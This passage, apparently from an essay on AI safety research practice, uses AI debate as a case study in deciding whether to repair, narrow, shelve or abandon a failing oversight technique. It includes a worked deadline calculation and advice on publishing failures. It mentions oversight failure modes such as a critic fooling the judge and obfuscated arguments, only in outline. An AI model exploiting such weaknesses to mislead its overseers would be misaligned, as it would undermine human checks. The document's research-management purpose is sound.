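Dated records of who left the work and why would help to separate these explanations, as would a comparison with iterated amplification, which has an equivalent problem. The objection probably caused a delay if researchers left both lines of work soon after 2020 and gave it as their reason, but probably not if they left because they could not yet train good debaters. Nobody seems to have collected this evidence, so the delay is a guess, although the improvement is well documented.

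### Four choices

A team whose technique fails a test can repair it, narrow the claims made for it, shelve it or abandon it. Different parts of the debate programme suit different choices.

| Choice | When it makes sense | Example from debate | What to write down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair by a deadline | The fault is in the implementation or an assumption that could be replaced | Stopping the critic from fooling the judge | The date, the budget and the test it must pass |
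| Narrow the claim | The technique works under conditions that people can recognise | Using debate only for stable arguments | The conditions, and how to check them |
| Shelve | The idea may be sound, but the next step needs something that doesn't exist | Handling fragile arguments | What would reopen the work |
| Abandon | The central idea is wrong, or a simpler method does the same job | Relying on debaters with unlimited computing power | The reason, and which related ideas share the fault |

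The note on a shelved technique should name an observable event that would justify resuming work. "When models improve" is too vague. For fragile arguments, the event might be someone finding a usable pattern in human judgments that avoids the limit Li and colleagues proved.

### Setting a deadline

A team can estimate how long to keep trying. Let p be the probability that the technique is repairable, h the chance that a month's work succeeds if it is, V the value of success and c the monthly cost. After m months without success, the probability that it is repairable has fallen to

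pₘ = p(1 − h)^m / [p(1 − h)^m + 1 − p],

and another month is worth paying for only while pₘhV is greater than c.

Suppose p is 50%, h is 20%, V is 100 and c is 5. The team should continue while pₘ is above 25%. After four failed months, pₘ is about 29%, and after five it is just under 25%, so the deadline is five months. If c were 2 instead, the deadline would be ten months.

These numbers are invented, and a real team would have to guess all of them. It should still do so before starting the repair, because once the work is under way, a near miss will always look like a reason to continue for another month. A missed deadline is usually a reason to shelve a technique rather than abandon it, because the technique may still be repairable. In this example, the chance of that is still about one in four when the team stops after five months.

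### Endless patching and giving up too soon

A team is probably stuck in endless patching if every new attack needs its own rule and slightly different attacks keep succeeding. It may also start choosing easier tests, or add conditions in the details without changing its main claim. The simplest check is to ask the team to predict, before the next test, which attacks the repaired version will stop. If they can't, or keep predicting wrongly, they don't understand why the technique fails.

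The team running the human debates of 2018 to 2020 kept adding rules, which could have looked like endless patching. One of those rules, cross-examination, achieved more than the team had designed it to do, and that was a reason to continue. When no new rule of the same kind seemed to help with the obfuscated arguments problem, the team had reason to change course.

A team has probably given up on a technique too soon if it tested only one small model, if the technique failed because of formatting or a software bug, or if nobody tried replacing the part that broke. Builders of image-classifier defences made the opposite mistake, too often assuming that a small change had fixed a broken defence. Before abandoning a technique, a team should be able to describe the fault well enough to predict that a different version would fail in the same way. The obfuscated arguments problem met that standard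 because it also applied to other methods that break a question into smaller ones.

### Publishing failures

Publishing a failure mostly benefits other people, who avoid repeating the work and may find a repair that the original team missed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues could build on the 2020 report on debate because it described the failure precisely, gave examples and listed the repairs already tried.

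Reporting a failed test takes researchers time and may hurt their reputation, so funders and laboratories that want such reports should pay for them. A useful report states which version failed, how it was tested, whether the fault seems to lie in the idea, an assumption or the implementation, and what would change the researchers' minds. If the technique already protects a product, the researchers should privately warn the affected companies before publishing the report, and withhold the working attack until those companies have had time to respond.

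Authors who are attached to an idea can easily blame each failure on the implementation. Critics usually see only the published version, and they get more credit for breaking a whole approach than for finding a bug. Both tendencies affected research on sparse autoencoders. Early claims were too strong, and some people read later criticism as ruling out every use of the technique.

Debate's builders were often also its critics. Christiano helped propose the method and later helped report its most serious failure. Irving, who also proposed it, worked on the 2023 and 2025 repairs. The researchers who found the error in the 2025 proof became its co-authors and then designed a better protocol. Other teams could also offer authorship to anyone who finds a serious fault and helps work out what it means.
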